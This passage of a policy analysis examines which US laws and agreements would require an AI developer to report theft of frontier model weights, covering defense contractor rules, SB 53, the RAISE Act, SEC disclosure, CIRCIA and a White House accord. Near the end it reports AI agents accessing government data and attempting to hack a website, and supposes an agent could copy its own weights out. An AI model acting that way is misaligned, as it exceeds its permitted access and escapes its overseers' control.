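| Classified network that a cleared contractor operates | The Defense Department | Immediately | 32 CFR part 117 | Telling other developers, if classification allows it |
| | The FBI | Promptly | 32 CFR part 117 | |

The first version should worry the government most, because the training cluster may also hold newer models that the developer hasn't released. The government is also least likely to hear about the theft in this version.

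A company that reports a theft to the Defense Department must still file any reports that other laws require. Some of those laws apply to AI developers whether or not they work for the department.

### California and New York require a report only after someone is hurt

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the definition, which has four parts. The first is "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights, but only if it "results in death or bodily injury." The others are harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

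Theft alone therefore doesn't count. This exclusion may have been deliberate. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a forum post about the bill, notes that new amendments added the condition of death or injury.

New York narrowed its law in a similar way. The original RAISE Act covered a "safety incident" that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm," according to the bill text from the New York State Senate. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* lists the compromise or release of model weights among those incidents. A foreign state's theft of a model capable of helping with biological weapons would probably have met that test on the day it happened. But the amended version, which the governor signed in March 2026, has California's condition. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026),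 an alert from the law firm Wiley.

Suppose that in March 2027 the foreign state uses the stolen model to attack a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The theft would then arguably have resulted in a death, and the developer would have 15 days to tell California. It would have 72 hours to tell New York once it knew enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident had occurred. But the developer would first have to connect the attack to its own model, and it might never do so, because intelligence services don't usually disclose which tools they use.

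Both laws also require a report within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This rule doesn't cover a theft that has hurt nobody, because such a theft isn't a critical safety incident. A state lawyer could object that a rule about imminent risk is pointless if someone must already be injured. The developer would answer that the rule still has a purpose, because it covers incidents that continue after the first injury and models that deceive their developers, for which the definition requires no injury.

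A state might instead treat the theft as a catastrophic risk that has come about, since that category includes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. California defines property to include intangible property, and the weights of a leading model could be worth that much. But the frontier model itself must do one of several things, such as carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evade its developer's control. Spies who log in and copy the weights wouldn't meet that requirement. The argument would be stronger if an AI agent stole the weights on its own, though the developer could say that it still had the weights and so hadn't lost any property. A fall in the developer's share price wouldn't count, because a provision excludes lost equity value, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

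Both laws also apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so they wouldn't require a report about a smaller model even if someone died.

The two laws do more to prevent thefts than to reveal them. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework describing how it protects unreleased model weights from unauthorized changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. "Unreleased" probably includes the weights of a model that the public can use but not download. The developer must follow this framework whether or not it has a defense agreement. If it had promised that two people must approve every copy of the weights, but the spies needed only one stolen account, the developer could face a penalty. In New York the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

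The laws' weakness is that each developer chooses what to promise. A vague framework is harder to violate than a precise one, so the laws may discourage the detail outsiders need to judge a company's security. Developers may also redact details that would help an attacker, which is reasonable but makes companies even harder to compare.

### Investors may hear before the government does

A 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule requires companies listed on a US exchange, such as Google's parent Alphabet, to publicly disclose material cybersecurity incidents. The rule defines an incident as an unauthorized event on or through a company's information systems that "jeopardizes" the confidentiality, integrity or availability of those systems or the information in them. This includes systems the company uses but does not own, such as those of a cloud host.

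Theft alone can require a filing here, but only if it is material, meaning a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company must decide whether the theft is material without unreasonable delay, and if it is, has four business days from that decision to file. If the developer in the example were listed and decided on Wednesday, December 16 that the theft was material, it would have to file by Tuesday, December 22.

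It is hard to accept that a theft of weights isn't material to a company whose main product is access to its models, because an investor would want to know that a foreign government, and perhaps that government's AI companies, now had the same product. The company could still argue that the theft isn't material because copying the weights doesn't interrupt its service or immediately lose it any customers. It might add that it plans to replace the model in a few months.

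Still, the rule is a poor way to alert the government. It applies only to listed companies, and it requires them to describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its likely effect on the business, but not how the spies got in. The filing is public, so the spies can see it as soon as the government can. The US attorney general can delay it, at first for up to 30 days, if disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. A developer that wanted a delay would have to tell the government about the theft before filing, so the rule may still lead to an early private report.

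### A federal rule that has not arrived

A general federal duty to report such a theft may come from the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a proposed rule in April 2024 and missed an October 2025 deadline to finish it. Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that the final rule went to the White House for review on October 1 and was still pending on November 10. For now, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA.

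Once the rule takes effect, covered organizations must report a serious incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. The 2024 proposal would cover most companies above small-business size in the critical infrastructure sectors. These sectors include information technology, so large AI developers would probably be covered. Companies would have to report a substantial loss of confidentiality even if no one was hurt and the stolen information didn't belong to the government. If the final rule keeps this coverage and this reporting standard, it would probably apply to the theft from the commercial training cluster, which the defense rules do not cover.

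The final rule may not keep the proposed requirements, because many commenters asked CISA to narrow the scope and reduce the burden. In *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026) look for signs of the final rule in meetings that CISA held in June. Companies may have had another chance to influence the rule during the White House review, which *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* describes as a window for last-minute input.

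Until then, the developer can report to CISA voluntarily, and a federal program can protect what it submits from public disclosure. In November CISA introduced a form with a question about the cause of an incident, including whether it involved an insider threat. The answer would be useful after a theft of weights, because a dishonest researcher and a stolen password call for different warnings to other companies.

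Another set of rules would extend duties like the Defense Department's to contractors across the government. *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026) reported in October that the rules were close to completion and would require contractors to report breaches within 72 hours. But they cover controlled unclassified information, so they would help in the second version of the theft but not the first.

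### The White House accord

An accord that the White House announced on September 29, 2026 covers all four developers with 2025 awards, including xAI through its owner, SpaceX. Meta and Nvidia also signed. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

The accord had no dates until December. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, each company then agreed to the following:

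- By December 31, 2026, it will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls.
- By January 31, 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls.
- By the same date, it will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

None of these commitments requires a company to report a stolen model. An auditor could examine how a company protects its weights, but the list refers to "model safety" and "technical safety controls," and a company could interpret both as referring to what its models do. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing, so on December 31 a company could have fully met the first deadline without anyone outside having looked at its training cluster.

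Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. The question is fair, although Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules about who may do them. The accord leaves each company to hire its own auditor and set its own minimum standards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the deal as "police yourselves." CMMC at least approved its assessors and gave them 110 requirements to check.

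The accord may still matter a little in court. Federal law forbids companies from deceiving their customers, so a developer that publicly and falsely claimed to have met the accord's standards could face legal action, even though signing was voluntary.

### Three real events

None of the following events was a theft of weights, and nothing public shows that a defense contractor's reporting duty applied to any of them.

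In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had exported data from Mixpanel, which provided web analytics for OpenAI's developer platform. The data included some customers' names and email addresses, but no prompts, passwords or payment details. OpenAI already had its defense agreement, but the breach would have been reportable to the Pentagon only if Mixpanel had covered defense information on its systems or a role in operationally critical support. There is no sign of either.

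Mixpanel noticed the attacker on November 9 and gave OpenAI the affected data on November 25, 16 days later. Under the defense rules, a subcontractor with covered defense information would have had to report to both the department and OpenAI within 72 hours.

**Large-scale distillation** means training a model on a large number of another model's outputs. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The accounts used Anthropic's commercial service, and nothing public suggests that they reached a system with defense data, so a defense reporting duty probably didn't apply, however much the exchanges helped the three companies.

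SB 53 didn't require a report either, because the accounts received Claude's answers rather than its weights and nobody was hurt. If Anthropic had been a listed company at the time, it would have been less clear whether the SEC's rule required one. The accounts were unauthorized, but the answers a service gives its users may not be confidential information. A rule about stolen weights wouldn't cover distillation, even though both theft and distillation can help a foreign company catch up.

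Nextgov reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the SEC and tried to hack an Education Department website. Those systems belonged to civilian agencies, so the incident would not have triggered OpenAI's duty to report as a defense contractor unless it also affected one of the company's own covered systems or the defense information on it. Civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA, so any duty to report fell on the targeted agencies. SB 53 covers a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury, or harm on a catastrophic scale.

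An agent that can break into a government website, as in this event, might also be able to copy its own weights to an outside server. If it did so from a commercial cluster, the Defense Department would get no report, as in the first version of the theft.

### Defense agreements or rules for every developer

The Trump administration prefers to work with AI companies rather than regulate them, and the vice president praised that approach when the White House announced the accord, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. The administration's June 2026 executive order also relies on collaboration to harden private systems and protect American intellectual property from adversaries, as Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) describes it.

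Defense agreements suit this approach. The department and a developer can negotiate them in weeks, without waiting for Congress, and fit the terms to how the developer works. The department can also offer things that a general rule can't easily provide, such as classified warnings about a particular foreign intelligence service, or help from people who know how such services operate. And it can keep the details secret, which is sensible when they describe how to reach the weights.

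Critics can reply that the department has little leverage, since it initially committed only about $2 million each to OpenAI and Anthropic. Security terms also usually lapse when the relationship ends, as it did with Anthropic. A developer that never sells to the department would have no such terms. Section 1513 can't fix this, because it applies only to AI that the department acquires.

The 2025 agreements are heavily redacted, so if they don't protect weights, Congress and the public may find out only after a theft.

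*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticizes SB 53 for lacking a good way to stay up to date and argues for binding federal rules. Under its proposal, federal agencies could start formal standard-setting, building on the practices that developers have already promised to follow, and hold companies to the resulting standards. Such a law is attractive for protecting weights because the harm from a theft doesn't depend on who the developer's customers are. Four companies with identical models would have identical duties, and a company couldn't avoid them by keeping defense data on a separate server.

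Opponents of a detailed federal standard can point to CIRCIA, which Congress passed in 2022 and still had no final rule more than four years later. Attackers change their methods faster than that. A detailed standard might also require every developer to spend money on the same controls even though their weaknesses differ, and it could slow research that the government wants to keep ahead of China's. The burden would be greatest for the smallest developers, though a revenue threshold like the one in SB 53 would spare them.

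These objections are much stronger against a general security standard than against a general duty to report. A duty to report doesn't restrict how researchers work, and it requires little effort when nothing has gone wrong. A report would let the government warn other developers while the same spies might still be inside their networks, and adjust its plans if a rival had just gained a leading model. The main risk is that the report would leak, but the government already handles more sensitive reports from contractors, and SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law.

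A general law should probably require every frontier developer to report a theft of weights, while defense agreements should cover the protections that are too demanding or too secret for such a law. Senator Gillibrand's bill would do part of this, but it would bind only companies that have an agreement with the department.

A federal reporting duty could take the place of the state ones, because California and New York can both accept compliance with a designated federal rule instead of their own incident reports. In California, the federal rule must be at least substantially equivalent to the state's and must aim to detect or reduce catastrophic risk. A federal rule that made theft reportable by itself could be stricter than California's on that point, but it would also have to cover the other incidents on the state's list, including models that deceive their developers.
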